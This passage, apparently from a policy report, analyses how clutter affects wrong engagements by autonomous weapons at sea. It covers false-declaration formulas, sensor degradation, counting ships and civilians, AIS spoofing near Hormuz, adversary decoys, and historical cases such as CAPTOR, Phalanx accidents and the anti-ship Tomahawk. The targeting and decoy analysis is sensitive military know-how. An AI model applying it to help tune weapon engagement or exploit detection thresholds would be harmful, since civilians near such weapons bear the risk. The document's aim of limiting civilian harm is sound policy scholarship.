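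Searching half the area has the same effect on x as halving the density of false targets, which gives some mathematical support to the ICRC's proposed limits on area. Kish and colleagues also studied a search for a target whose approximate position is known, in which the munition spirals outward from the most likely spot. In their example, the search continued to ten times the standard deviation of the target's position, far beyond where the target was likely to be. With one fixed threshold for the whole flight, capping the chance of a false attack at 20% cut the chance of a correct one from 62% to 6%. When they let the threshold vary, the best solution was to switch the sensor off partway, and the munition did substantially better under the same cap.

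In the model, if a weapon can fire repeatedly and nobody stops it, its chance of at least one wrong engagement in the same clutter is 1 − e^(−x), which is about 10%, 63% and 99% for the three rows of the table.

### What clutter does to the sensor

A crowded background also makes the sensor perform worse. The examples so far left this out by holding d and f constant while the number of non-targets changed. *Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion* (2025) describes the problem for synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image of the ground from radar echoes. Recognition software tends to pick up background features that mislead it when it is used somewhere else.

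In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) of the German Aerospace Center measured part of the effect for small drones. They trained a widely used type of image detector on about 124,000 frames of thermal video, tested it on about 70,000 frames from other recordings in the same collection, and sorted the results by background.

| Background | Drones missed | Detections that were false |
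| --- | --- | --- |
| Water | 12% | 1.3% |
| Sky | 22% | 3.3% |
| Urban areas | 68% | 2.4% |
| Buildings | 64% | 11.1% |

The last column corresponds to the share in the first formula, except that it counts detections in single frames. A weapon would probably need several detections in a row before it fired. The pattern is clear for missed drones but mixed for false detections. Scenes with buildings had by far the most false detections, partly because the detector mistook aircraft for drones, but urban areas had a lower share than open sky. The experiment is therefore good evidence that clutter lowers d, but only moderate evidence that it raises f.

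More training on difficult scenes might not be enough, since 43% of the training frames already came from scenes with buildings. But the drones' size and contrast with the background also affected the results, and Lenhard and colleagues could not fully separate these effects.

An unfamiliar background can reduce accuracy more than a difficult but familiar one. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a collection of radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. When training and test images came from the same mix of scenes, the best of ten methods identified the vehicle correctly 96.4% of the time. When the methods were trained only on sandstone and bare soil scenes and tested on city, factory and woodland scenes, the best result was 33.6%.

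Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, used the same images to find out how much of this loss came from the background. He trained one network on the full images, another on images with the vehicle blanked out, and a third on images with everything blanked out except a square around the vehicle. The second network identified the vehicle correctly from the background alone 75.6% of the time in the simple training scenes, but only 6.9% of the time in the new, cluttered scenes. The accuracy of the network given full images fell from 96.8% to 22.8%, while the one given only the square scored 30.8% in the new scenes.

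So the background caused some of the network's errors, but removing most of it recovered only eight of the 74 percentage points lost. Much of the rest probably comes from changes in the vehicle's own image, because nearby buildings and trees can hide part of the vehicle or add their reflections to the image.

Neither radar experiment measures f, since every image showed one of the 40 vehicles and the software only had to identify which. Another of Shaya's tests comes closer. He trained a network on images of 30 vehicle types from the viewing angle used in the test, but on images of the other ten types only from an angle 45 degrees away. In the test, the network labelled 89.5% of the images of those ten types as one of the other 30. If a weapon's library covered enemy trucks well and local delivery vans badly, it might mistake the vans for enemy trucks in the same way. A weapon that could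 reject a poor match might do better, though, since the network had no "none of these" option.

Even tests on military footage may not measure how often detectors mistake civilian objects for military ones. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested publicly available detectors on new recordings of tanks, armoured vehicles, cars and people. The best approached 30% average precision, a score that rewards finding objects without raising false alarms. But the test merged civilian and military vehicles into one class, which was reasonable for detectors trained on civilian images. Labelling a family car a "vehicle" therefore counted as correct, and the results don't show how often the detectors would mistake the car for a tank.

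If clutter worsens all three quantities, the effects multiply. Suppose that moving from open water to a harbour raises r from 0.1 to 10, raises f from 0.01 to 0.05, and lowers d from 0.95 to 0.5. Then 50% of engagements would be wrong, compared with 9.5% if only r had changed. These values of d and f are invented, but the experiments suggest that clutter shifts both in these directions. Trials over open water are therefore a poor guide to the same weapon's error rate near a coast.

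### Errors that come in groups

An average false-declaration rate can hide large differences between kinds of object. Jacques gives an example with three types of non-target, which a munition attacks by mistake 5%, 10% and 20% of the time. These types make up 60%, 10% and 30% of the non-targets, so the average rate is 10%. If one munition has mistaken an object for a target, the object is more likely to be of a type that is often mistaken for one, so the chance that a second munition makes the same mistake rises to 14.5%.

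Correlated errors weaken the case for checking a target with a second, similar sensor. If the errors were independent, requiring two munitions to classify the same object as a target would cut the false-declaration rate from 10% to 1%. In Jacques's example the rate falls to 1.45%, which is still a large improvement. In the extreme case, where the sensor always mistakes the same tenth of non-targets for targets and never mistakes the rest, a second look of the same kind would not lower the rate at all.

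Jacques also simulated how confirmation affects the mission's success rate, assuming independent errors. With many false targets and a moderately lethal warhead, confirmation raised the rate from 14% to 38%. With few false targets and a more lethal warhead, it lowered the rate slightly, from 72% to 70%, because real targets sometimes went unconfirmed. Confirmation is therefore most useful in heavy clutter, provided that the second sensor doesn't share the first one's weaknesses.

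Grouped errors also make the rule of three less reassuring, since it requires independent trials. The 70,000 test frames in the drone experiment came from only 60 recordings, and consecutive frames of the same drone against the same wall are nearly one trial repeated. Similarly, 300,000 radar images of a few dozen boats would not establish that a weapon is safe around fishing boats in general. If none of the 30 trials that suffice in an empty area includes a helicopter, they too give little information about what the weapon will do when one arrives.

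When errors are grouped, many mistakes may happen together. A weapon whose target profile happens to fit one local design of ferry may work without incident for months and then fire on every ferry of that design that passes. Its long-run average error rate could be the same as that of a weapon with scattered errors, but it would do far more harm on its worst day.

### Harm that the share leaves out

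The formulas cover only what the weapon engages, not who or what is nearby. A strike on the correct truck counts as a success even if it kills five people at a bus stop. If nothing in a town resembled the target, r would be zero and so would the wrong share, but every correct engagement would still put residents in danger.

The formulas also give every mistake the same weight. To estimate harm, the chance of each mistake has to be multiplied by the number of people it would hurt. The examples here use d = 0.95 and f = 0.01 again and assume that everyone aboard an aircraft or boat hit by mistake dies. In open airspace, suppose one airliner carrying 150 people appears for every ten missiles. The wrong share is about 0.1%, and expected deaths are about 0.16 per engagement. Near a coast, suppose ten fishing boats with crews of three appear for every target. The wrong share is 9.5%, about ninety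 times higher, but expected deaths are about 0.29 per engagement, less than twice as high.

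## How can clutter be measured?

To use the clutter ratio r, a navy has to estimate how many non-targets its weapon will meet in a particular stretch of sea. No instrument measures this directly. Engineers measure how difficult a scene is for a sensor, researchers and traffic authorities count ships and aircraft, and targeting staff and drone regulators estimate how many people are on the ground. These measures can give conflicting results for the same place. For example, a calm bay with fifty fishing boats is an easy scene for a radar, but the number of non-targets makes it a bad place to leave an anti-ship weapon switched on.

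### How hard the scene is for the sensor

The signal-to-clutter ratio (SCR) describes how well a target stands out from its surroundings. A common form is

SCR = |target mean − background mean| / background standard deviation

where the means are average brightness or echo strength. If a boat is 20 units brighter than the sea around it and the sea's brightness has a standard deviation of 5, the SCR is 4. If wind roughens the water and doubles the standard deviation, the SCR of the same boat falls to 2.

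When the readings follow a bell curve, the SCR determines how many false alarms come with a given detection rate. The review *Performance modeling of electro-optical devices for military target acquisition* (2019) explains this for the closely related signal-to-noise ratio. Suppose a detector flags anything more than three standard deviations above the background mean. With an SCR of 4, it catches 84% of targets and produces about 1,350 false alarms in an image of a million empty cells. With an SCR of 6, the threshold could be raised to five standard deviations, and the detector would still catch 84% of targets but produce less than one false alarm per image on average.

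Real backgrounds often don't follow a bell curve. In *Analysis of high-resolution land clutter*, which studied echoes recorded by a fixed radar at Malvern in England, small areas with unusual echoes caused most of the false alarms. *Maritime surveillance radar Part 2*, by Watts, Baker and Ward, uses a statistical model of sea echoes in which their average strength varies from place to place. The average SCR for a whole area can therefore look reassuring even though one line of breakers repeatedly sets off the detector.

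The result also depends on how much background the calculation includes. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) distinguishes the signal-to-clutter ratio (SCR), which uses a window around the target, from a version that uses the whole image. A boat in front of a harbour wall might have a low SCR but score well on the whole-image version.

Research on how clutter affects the search for military targets goes back at least to Schmieder and Weathersby's *Detection Performance in Clutter with Variable Resolution* (1983). They gave observers unlimited time to find military targets in simulated natural and man-made backgrounds on a television monitor, and measured how the chance of detection varied with the target's resolution at several signal-to-clutter ratios (SCRs). To measure clutter, they divided the image into cells about twice the size of the target,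 averaged the variance in brightness within the cells, and took the square root. This measure gives much more weight to patches about as large as the target than to gradual changes across the whole image.

Doll and Schmieder (1993), in *Observer false alarm effects on detection in clutter*, found that in moderate and high clutter the resolution an observer needs depends significantly on the probability of a false alarm. A detection rate for a cluttered scene is therefore hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate.

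Later metrics are meant to measure clutter without reference to a target. Edge density is the share of the image that consists of edges, and feature congestion measures how much colour, contrast and orientation vary locally. *Can Peripheral Representations Improve Clutter Metrics on Complex Scenes?* (2016) describes how researchers check such scores against people's clutter ratings, search times, hits and false alarms. These checks make the scores useful for predicting how a human operator will cope, but they provide only indirect evidence about automatic detectors.

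False alarms per square kilometre are closer to what a commander needs, because multiplying the rate by the search area gives the expected number of false alarms. A detector with 0.1 false alarms per square kilometre would produce about 50 over 500 square kilometres. In Jacques's model this rate is f·α, the false-declaration rate times the density of false targets. One false target per square kilometre with f = 0.1 gives the same rate as ten with f = 0.01, so a low rate can mean either an empty area or a good classifier in a crowded one. The crowded area is much more dangerous than the empty one if a type of boat arrives that the classifier was not trained on.

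### Counting ships and aircraft

The easiest way to count ships is with the automatic identification system (AIS), in which ships broadcast their identity and position by transponder. AIS counts are cheap and cover most of the world, but they miss many vessels.

*Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) compared AIS broadcasts with satellite radar images of coastal waters from 2017 to 2021. It found that 72–76% of industrial fishing vessels, and 21–30% of the activity of other vessels such as tankers and ferries, did not appear in public tracking data. Rules on who must carry a transponder vary with country, size and activity, and satellites receive the signals poorly in some busy areas, so not all of these ships had switched one off. The size of the gap matters more to a commander than the reason for it. If the global share held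 locally, there would be about four times as many industrial fishing vessels as the AIS map showed.

The share of vessels that are silent varies too much from place to place for a navy to correct a local count with the global figure. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* (Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues, 2022) estimated that silent vessels made up about 35% of longline fishing activity in the open ocean north of Madagascar, but only 10% near French Polynesia and Kiribati's Line Islands.

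Radar doesn't depend on the ship's cooperation, but it can miss small vessels. The satellites that Paolo and colleagues used detected over 90% of vessels at least 50 metres long and over 70% of 25-metre vessels, but missed many under 15 metres. An open boat with three people aboard would probably not have appeared. The satellites also passed over a typical place only about once every six days. A warship's own radar can scan continuously, but it can detect low objects on the surface only as far as the horizon.

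The same study shows that averages can be misleading. Paolo and colleagues divided the waters they studied into cells about 11 kilometres across. Half of all vessel activity was in fewer than 3% of the cells, which supports the idea that most of the sea is nearly empty most of the time. Yet the satellites detected a vessel at least once in 84% of the cells. A commander could not use either figure alone to predict whether a particular cell would be empty at a given time.

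Measurements of clutter also depend on the season and the time of day. The waters west of the Korean Peninsula had the world's highest density of fishing vessels from 2017 to 2019. Activity there that did not appear in public tracking peaked every May, when China closed its own waters to fishing. Traffic can vary just as sharply within a day. If 120 boats leave a harbour between five and seven each morning and none pass at any other time, the average is five an hour, but the rate at dawn is sixty.

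Transponders give good coverage of airliners, but many light aircraft and gliders carry none, and military aircraft can switch theirs off. Drone regulators often estimate air traffic without counting it. JARUS's *SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024) sets out a risk assessment for civil drone flights, written by an international group of aviation authorities. It sorts airspace into four classes by how often a drone should expect to encounter other aircraft. The class depends on factors such as altitude, whether air traffic control manages the airspace, and whether there is an airport or a town below. This is practical, but a class describes typical traffic and gives little warning of a particular helicopter in the area on the day of a flight.

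### When the transponders are wrong

A silent ship makes an area look emptier than it is. A ship with a false position can cause two errors, because it appears where there is no ship and is missing from its real location. The conflict between Iran and the United States that began on 28 February 2026 has produced many examples around the Strait of Hormuz, although most of the figures come from companies that sell tracking data.

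*Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports that in March the tracking platform MarineTraffic found ships off the United Arab Emirates that appeared to be sailing in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz when they were not. A naval information centre counted more than 600 disruptions to satellite navigation in the region in 24 hours. Pole Star Global's *The Strait of Hormuz Has Become a Digital Minefield* reports that 231 of 3,396 ships, or about 7%, had suspicious positions. One tanker appeared to be travelling at 102 knots.

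The interference continued in June, when jamming affected 970 ships a day in the strait, according to a witness at a British parliamentary hearing reported in The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026). Ships can also report false positions outside war zones. In September, MarineLink's *Windward Maritime Report* (2026) described a Chinese research vessel that had stayed for days in the channel between Taiwan and the Philippines while its transponder reported a different position.

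Some of these errors are easy to catch, such as a tanker reported to be travelling at 102 knots. A plausible false track is harder to detect without radar or a camera, and these help only where they have coverage. Still, when radar detects an object with no matching transponder signal, the commander knows that the AIS count is too low.

### Counting people

The US military's method for estimating civilian casualties is the most detailed public example of a measure based on people. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), which a classified version has since replaced, describes five levels of analysis. In the first four, planners check whether civilians or civilian buildings lie within the radius of the weapon's effects, and whether a different weapon or fuze would spare them. If that isn't enough, the fifth level estimates casualties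 for each affected building:

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet / 1,000) × population density × casualty factor

The density comes from a table with columns for day, night and special events, and rows for types of building such as apartments, schools, factories and stadiums. The cells are blank in the published version because each regional command fills in its own figures. The casualty factor is 1 or 0.25, depending on the weapon and on how close the building is.

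Suppose a strike would affect 2,000 square feet of an apartment block that holds six people per 1,000 square feet at night and two by day. With a casualty factor of 0.25, the estimate is three casualties at night and one by day. If the rules of engagement set a cut-off of one, planners would mark the target for attack by day only. The method therefore accounts for daily peaks in occupancy better than a single average would.

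The estimate also leaves out people who are passing through, unless planners have precise data on them, and the Joint Chiefs warn against presenting the result as a precise count. Defense Daily reports criticism that the estimates may be systematically too high in some cases and too low in others. CICDE's *Estimation des dommages collatéraux* (2014), a French joint doctrine publication, likewise treats such an estimate as a decision aid rather than a restrictive framework.

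The method is also poorly suited to autonomous weapons. Its table has no row for boats or open water, and the calculation starts from a target that somebody has already chosen. Anyone using a weapon that chooses its own target would have to repeat the estimate for every place it might strike.

SORA, the civil drone method, starts from an area instead. The operator works out where the drone could come down if it went out of control, finds the highest population density in that area, and uses it to look up a ground-risk class. Operators in higher classes must meet stricter requirements.

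| People per km² | JARUS's description | Class, 1 m drone | Class, 8 m drone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controlled area | Closed to the public, or extremely remote | 1 | 2 |
| Under 5 | Remote | 2 | 4 |
| Under 50 | Lightly populated | 3 | 5 |
| Under 500 | Sparsely populated | 4 | 6 |
| Under 5,000 | Suburban | 5 | 7 |
| Under 50,000 | High-density metropolitan | 6 | 8 |
| Over 50,000 | Assemblies of people | 7 | Outside the method |

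Large bodies of water "away from expected boat traffic" fall into the top row, which provides an official definition of an empty sea. Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, has adopted this version of SORA, and Finland has accepted only this version for new applications since 31 March 2026, according to Traficom's *EASA has published the SORA 2.5 risk assessment methodology*.

Whether an area falls above or below a threshold can depend on the size of the squares on the map. *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem*, by Cernan, Denele and Markert, gives the example of a single house with four residents. On a grid of one-kilometre squares, the density is 4 people per square kilometre, which is remote. On the 200-metre grid that JARUS suggests for low flights, it is 100, two rows further down. The three worked for a consultancy and a drone operator and want approvals to be easier, but their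 arithmetic is right. Another problem is that the census data behind EASA's population map show where people live, not where they are at a given hour.

A threshold for the density of people can't serve as a threshold for the density of non-targets. West of Korea, for example, Paolo and colleagues found about 40 fishing vessels per 1,000 square kilometres. If each carried ten people, the average density would be 0.4 people per square kilometre, far below SORA's limit for a remote area. On a 200-metre grid, however, any square with a boat in it would have 250 people per square kilometre. Using the average is reasonable for a small drone that might crash, because the chance of hitting a boat is tiny. But a weapon that searched the same 1,000 square kilometres for ships would encounter about 40 civilian vessels that resemble its targets. SORA doesn't require that vessel count, which is the figure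 that matters for the weapon. JARUS also excludes carrying weapons from the method, so none of SORA's classes amounts to approval for an armed drone.

### What sixty quiet periods prove

A navy could avoid some of these problems by watching the area itself. Suppose a ship watches a patch of sea for 60 ten-minute periods and detects no vessel. By the rule of three, the navy can be 95% confident only that the chance of a vessel in any one period is below 3/60, or about 5%. So ten hours without a detection are compatible with an average of one vessel every three or four hours.

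If the weapon will be active for two hours, or 12 periods, a 5% chance in each period gives about a 45% chance that at least one vessel appears. The ship would need about 3,000 empty periods, or three weeks of continuous watching, to bring the upper limit for a single period down to 0.1%.

The 5% limit also holds only if the sensor would have detected any vessel present. If the ship's radar picks up only 70% of small boats, the limit rises to about 7%. If the radar can't pick up wooden boats, for example because their echoes are weaker than those from the waves, then 60 empty periods are no evidence about wooden boats.

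Conditions have to stay the same as well. Ten hours of watching at night reveal little about the fishing fleet that leaves at dawn. The rule of three also needs independent periods, and 60 periods during one storm that keeps boats in harbour are closer to one observation than to 60. It would be better to spread the periods over different days, hours and weather.

Traffic can also change faster than anyone can gather new data. In the week to 7 August 2026, 39 ships passed through the Strait of Hormuz, about 4% of the average before the conflict, according to UKMTO's *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026), a British naval office's summary for merchant shipping. None of the 18 outbound ships used the official shipping lanes. A traffic map from January would have been wrong about the number of ships and their routes.

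The 4% figure may understate how busy the strait was, because UKMTO counts only complete passages and relies on AIS alone, which misses ships that had stopped transmitting. At the start of the conflict, naval analysts expected waiting ships to gather near ports and anchorages, according to The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf are experiencing navigation problems*, so some of the traffic had probably moved rather than disappeared.

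### Clutter that an adversary adds

An enemy, unlike a storm or a fishing season, can change the clutter in response to a navy's assessment. Armed forces have long used chaff (strips of metal that reflect radar), flares and dummy vehicles against sensors. They can also fill an area with real objects. MarineLink, citing data from the tracking company Windward, reported that satellite images from 26 September 2026 showed about 75 fast craft off Khasab, on the Strait of Hormuz, the largest such group since late June. The images don't establish why the craft were there, but any crew that had judged the water clear that morning would have needed to assess it again.

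Militaries rarely publish how many decoys they use or how many shots the decoys attract, so it is hard to say how common the problem is. An enemy that knows a ship turns off its automatic mode when civilian boats are near has a clear incentive to attack from among fishing boats or send boats that look like them. The captain then has to choose between a slower defence and a greater risk to civilians. The law of war forbids using civilians as shields, but one side's violation does not release the other from its duties towards those civilians.

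How soon an assessment can go out of date depends on how far away other craft are and how fast they move. If a ship has confirmed that nothing is within 15 kilometres, a boat at 30 knots could still arrive in about 16 minutes, and an aircraft at 900 kilometres an hour could arrive in one minute. An assessment made before activation therefore stays valid only briefly unless somebody keeps watching a wider area around the one where the weapon may fire. Continued watching helps less against decoys, because the watcher has to recognise them as such.

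### Is there a published threshold?

No military appears to have published a numerical clutter threshold for automatic engagement, such as a maximum number of boats per hundred square kilometres. Rules of engagement and weapon settings are usually secret, so unpublished thresholds may well exist.

The closest thing to a limit on clutter was probably the American cut-off for expected civilian casualties, the number against which planners compared the estimate in the apartment example. Under the Joint Chiefs' methodology, the rules of engagement for each operation set its value. The US military removed the cut-off from its doctrine in 2018 and has replaced it with a broader process for reducing civilian harm, according to Defense Daily. Even when it was in force, the cut-off limited the expected harm from a strike on a chosen target, not the number of non-targets in an area where a weapon selected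 its own targets.

One reason for the absence may be that a single number would not suit every weapon. At the same detection rate and share of wrong engagements, a weapon with f = 0.001 can tolerate ten times as many non-targets per target as one with f = 0.01. A general threshold would be too strict for the better weapon or too loose for the worse one. Publishing it would also show an enemy how many boats it needs to send to exceed it.

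A navy could keep the numerical limit secret and still publish what an assessment has to contain: the area and period it covers, the smallest object the sensors would have detected, the hours and conditions of observation, and the date it expires. Outsiders could then judge whether the navy would have counted a sea as empty when there was an open boat on it with three people aboard.

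## Was automatic engagement accepted at sea because the sea is empty?

The emptiness of the sea explains the acceptance of some automatic weapons much better than others. It is a large part of the case for CAPTOR, an American mine that launched a torpedo at passing submarines. It matters less for ships' anti-missile guns, which people usually defend by arguing that attacks come too fast for humans to handle. Governments regulated contact mines in 1907 because they expected merchant ships to run into them.

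### Contact mines

A contact mine explodes when a hull touches it. Once a navy has laid one, nobody controls when it goes off or which ship it sinks. It doesn't distinguish warships from ferries, so its detection rate and false-declaration rate are about equal, and the share of its engagements that hit non-targets is r / (1 + r). If nine merchant ships pass for every enemy warship (r = 9), about nine in ten of the ships it hits will be merchant ships.

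The Hague Convention of 1907 allowed contact mines, although its preamble calls sea routes the common highway of all nations. Under the clutter argument, these mines would be acceptable only in water that merchant ships hardly use. According to the preamble, a ban was impossible at the time, so the drafters set limits instead. Free-floating mines had to disable themselves within an hour, while anchored mines could stay active indefinitely, as UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment* (2015) explains. An anchored mine that broke loose had to become harmless, and so did a torpedo that missed.

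The stricter rule for floating mines has more to do with the mines' movement than with the amount of shipping. Captains can steer round an anchored minefield once they know where it is, but a drifting mine can turn up anywhere. In *When Robots Rule the Waves?* (2016), the military ethicists Sparrow and Lucas point out that the law restricts drifting mines even though a given ship is unlikely to hit a given mine. If weapons were acceptable at sea simply because accidents were rare, a mine drifting in mid-ocean would have been one of the easiest to accept.

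### Sea mines and landmines

Most states have banned anti-personnel landmines, but no treaty bans sea mines, even though victims set off both. Clutter may partly explain the difference, since people farm and walk on old battlefields, while few vessels pass over any given patch of seabed.

But landmines and sea mines differ in many other ways. A footstep can set off a landmine, whereas a sea mine usually needs a vessel. Landmines are cheap, and both armies and rebel groups have scattered them in huge numbers, often without keeping records. Sea mines are used mostly by navies, which can chart them and warn shipping. Navies also have a strong reason to keep a weapon that can close an enemy port.

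Anti-vehicle mines help to separate these explanations. They lie on land, where buses and tractors can set them off, but the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines allows them. The treaty therefore distinguishes mines by whether people or vehicles set them off, not by how many civilians are nearby. Military need also matters. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have withdrawn from the treaty because they fear a Russian attack, although their countryside is no emptier than when they joined.

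### Homing torpedoes

*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), by the former US deputy defence secretary Robert Work, begins its history of such weapons with the Mark 24 "Fido", a torpedo that Allied aircraft first dropped in combat in May 1943. Hydrophones around its middle picked up a U-boat's noise, and the torpedo steered towards the sound with no further help from the aircrew. Work doesn't class Fido as autonomous, because the crew had already chosen the U-boat as the target.

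Fido still set a precedent for trusting a sensor to finish an attack on something the crew could no longer see. The emptiness of the Atlantic can't have been the main reason for that trust, because the U-boats were hunting convoys and so went where the merchant ships were. It probably mattered more that the crew knew an enemy submarine was nearby and dropped the torpedo close to it.

Germany introduced its own homing torpedo, the Zaunkönig, in 1943. It steered towards propeller noise and was meant to hit convoy escorts. It could also turn back towards the submarine that fired it, so U-boat crews dived deep after firing. German submarines were already sinking merchant ships without warning, so their commanders had little reason to mind if the torpedo hit a freighter instead of an escort.

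Later torpedoes vary in how much supervision they allow. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), a report on a meeting of government and independent experts, describes the Sea Hake, which an operator can redirect through a cable, and the MU90, which finds a submarine with its own sensors after launch. The MU90 is programmed not to operate above a set depth, which should keep it away from surface ships.

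### CAPTOR

The US Navy introduced the CAPTOR mine, short for "encapsulated torpedo", in 1979. The Navy planned to anchor it to the seabed in deep water, where its upward-looking sonar would listen for Soviet submarines. If it detected one during a war, it would release a homing torpedo. Nobody would supervise it, and according to a speaker at the ICRC's meeting, mines of this type could not receive messages once they were in place.

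Work calls the risk of an unintended attack extremely low. He says there were no civilian objects under water, the mine's software rejected surface ships, and friendly submarines would know where the minefields were and avoid them.

His point about civilian objects relies on the sea being empty, and Sparrow and Lucas make the same point more carefully. They write that few civilian submarines have the tonnage or acoustic signature of a military one, and that those that exist work mainly around oil rigs and undersea cables. But the surface above a CAPTOR could be full of shipping. A contact mine in the same place would sink freighters, while CAPTOR would not attack them because they didn't match its target profile. The sea was empty for CAPTOR only in the sense that very little in it resembled the target, so a narrow target profile can provide much of the protection that an empty location does.

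The precaution for friendly submarines assumes that they would be in the region, so it does not depend on the sea being empty. The ICRC's speaker added that governments would tell one another where they had laid such mines, to reduce the risk of hitting the wrong vessel.

CAPTOR drew no significant international outcry, but Sparrow and Lucas are wary of taking this as approval of autonomous weapons in open water. The mine stays in one place, and crews on the surface may feel they have little to fear from an anti-submarine weapon. It has also killed no non-combatants, but this is weak evidence of its reliability because the Navy built it for a war that never came, and it seems never to have fired at an enemy. A record with no engagements puts no limit on its error rate.

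The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons excludes mines, so CAPTOR doesn't officially count as an autonomous weapon, although Work thinks it otherwise has the attributes of one.

### Guns and missiles that defend a ship

The usual reason for automatic modes on warships is that a large attack leaves people too little time to respond. Work traces the automation of American air defence to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945, and then to the fear of atomic attack from the air. In the 1980s the Navy introduced Aegis, which combines a ship's radars, computers and missiles. Its automatic mode is meant for raids that would overwhelm the operators, who can override it and quickly return to manual control.

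Work considers this return to manual control especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby, so the presence of non-targets affects when a captain uses the automatic mode. But it doesn't explain why navies wanted the mode, and the Army's Patriot missile system had a similar one for use on land from the 1980s.

The Phalanx, a close-in gun on many American and allied ships, fires 20-millimetre rounds at up to 4,500 a minute. An incoming missile has no one aboard, and the gun protects the crew of its own ship. Leaving such a gun off can therefore lead to sailors' deaths, as it may have done on the frigate Stark in 1987.

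Close-in guns have also caused accidents when very few objects were nearby. On 4 June 1996, an American A-6E Intruder was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yugiri about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* reports that the weather was clear and that the target was made of radar-reflecting material to make it easier to lock on to. The ship's Phalanx gun shot down the jet instead. Both aviators ejected and survived.

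The clutter ratio in this exercise was at least 1, however empty the surrounding Pacific was, because there was one aircraft for one target. The two may also have been very close together. American officials said the target was about 2.5 miles behind the jet, but a Japanese official said the cable was 100 metres long. At the jet's speed of 340 knots, the target would have been about 23 seconds behind it by the American account and just over half a second behind by the Japanese one.

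The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996) reported that a Japanese navy official initially suspected a mechanical problem. The newspaper's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reported that a later inquiry blamed the gunnery officer, who had ordered the gun to fire before anyone contacted the plane to confirm its position, and the captain, who had not noticed the mistake. Since a person gave the order, the accident is poor evidence about automatic engagement. It is better evidence that supervision can fail even when almost nothing else in the sky could distract the supervisors.

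Friendly ships have been hit as well. In 1989 the Phalanx on the USS El Paso destroyed a target drone, fired again as the drone fell and hit the bridge of another American ship, killing an officer. During the Gulf War in 1991, rounds from the frigate Jarrett struck the battleship Missouri. By the usual account, the Jarrett's gun was in automatic mode and locked on to chaff that the Missouri had released, though some people suspect an operator's mistake.

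In each case the people in danger belonged to the fleet or its allies, so distance from civilian traffic did little to protect them. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* describes a recent example, in which the cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 in December 2024.

### The Tomahawk that searched for ships

In 1982 the US Navy began putting an anti-ship version of its Tomahawk cruise missile on surface ships. The crew fired it along a bearing towards an enemy ship that might be hundreds of kilometres away. If the ship wasn't at the estimated distance, Work explains, the missile flew a search pattern over the area the ship could have reached since launch. The crew could not send it new information in flight.

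The search area could be large. The missile flew at about three-quarters of the speed of sound, so it took half an hour to cover its effective range of 250 nautical miles (460 kilometres). In that time, a ship at 30 knots can travel 28 kilometres in any direction, which gives a search area of about 2,400 square kilometres. If the ship's reported position was already an hour old at launch, the area would be about 22,000 square kilometres. With one merchant ship per 5,000 square kilometres, the missile might come across four.

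Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2*, an article on a naval history blog, gives the results of a 1980s simulation without citing a source. Of 139 missiles, 17 hit the intended ship, 53 hit other enemy ships and 8 hit neutral ships. The other 61 presumably hit nothing, so about 10% of the hits were on neutral ships.

That figure would alarm a neutral government, but it probably wasn't why the Navy withdrew the missile. The Navy wanted 90% of the missiles to hit the intended ship, and in the simulation only 12% did. A history of the Tomahawk published by the U.S. Naval Institute says the anti-ship version was short-lived because the fleet could not yet identify and target ships at several hundred miles, and a fast ship could move a long way during the missile's flight. It doesn't mention neutral ships. Naval Gazing says planners tried to keep the missile away from innocent merchant ships, but it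 links the withdrawal to the end of the Cold War, after which the Navy converted the missiles to attack land targets.

Fear of striking neutral ships was therefore at most a contributing reason. It is also hard to separate from the missile's poor targeting, because a sensor that can't pick out the right warship also can't reliably exclude tankers.

LOCAAS, an American loitering weapon, was more clearly rejected on safety grounds. Its designers wanted it to find mobile missile launchers like those Iraq had hidden in 1991, often in open desert. It could search 62 square miles and destroy anything that matched its library of targets. According to Work, it passed its tests, but defence leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially over larger areas or longer flights. A data link would have let an operator intervene, but it would have added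 cost and given an enemy new weaknesses to exploit.

### Which explanation fits the record?

| Weapon | What it attacks | Objects that could set it off by mistake | Attack too fast for people? | Supervised? | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drifting contact mine | Ships | Many | No | No | Legal only if harmless within an hour |
| Anchored contact mine | Ships | Many | No | No | Legal, with precautions for shipping |
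| CAPTOR | Submarines | Very few | No | No | Accepted with little debate |
| Tomahawk anti-ship missile | Ships | Varied | No | No | Withdrawn, mainly for other reasons |
| Close-in gun | Missiles, aircraft | Varied | Yes | Yes | Accepted |
| Anti-personnel landmine | People | Many | No | No | Banned by most states |
| Anti-vehicle mine | Vehicles | Many | No | No | Restricted |

CAPTOR is hard to reconcile with the view that speed, self-defence or supervision makes autonomy acceptable, since it had none of them. The emptiness explanation is also hard to reconcile with close-in guns, because warships carry them through busy straits as well as across oceans. Neither explanation covers anchored contact mines, which remain legal. This suggests that governments will tolerate a good deal of danger to shipping if a weapon is useful enough.

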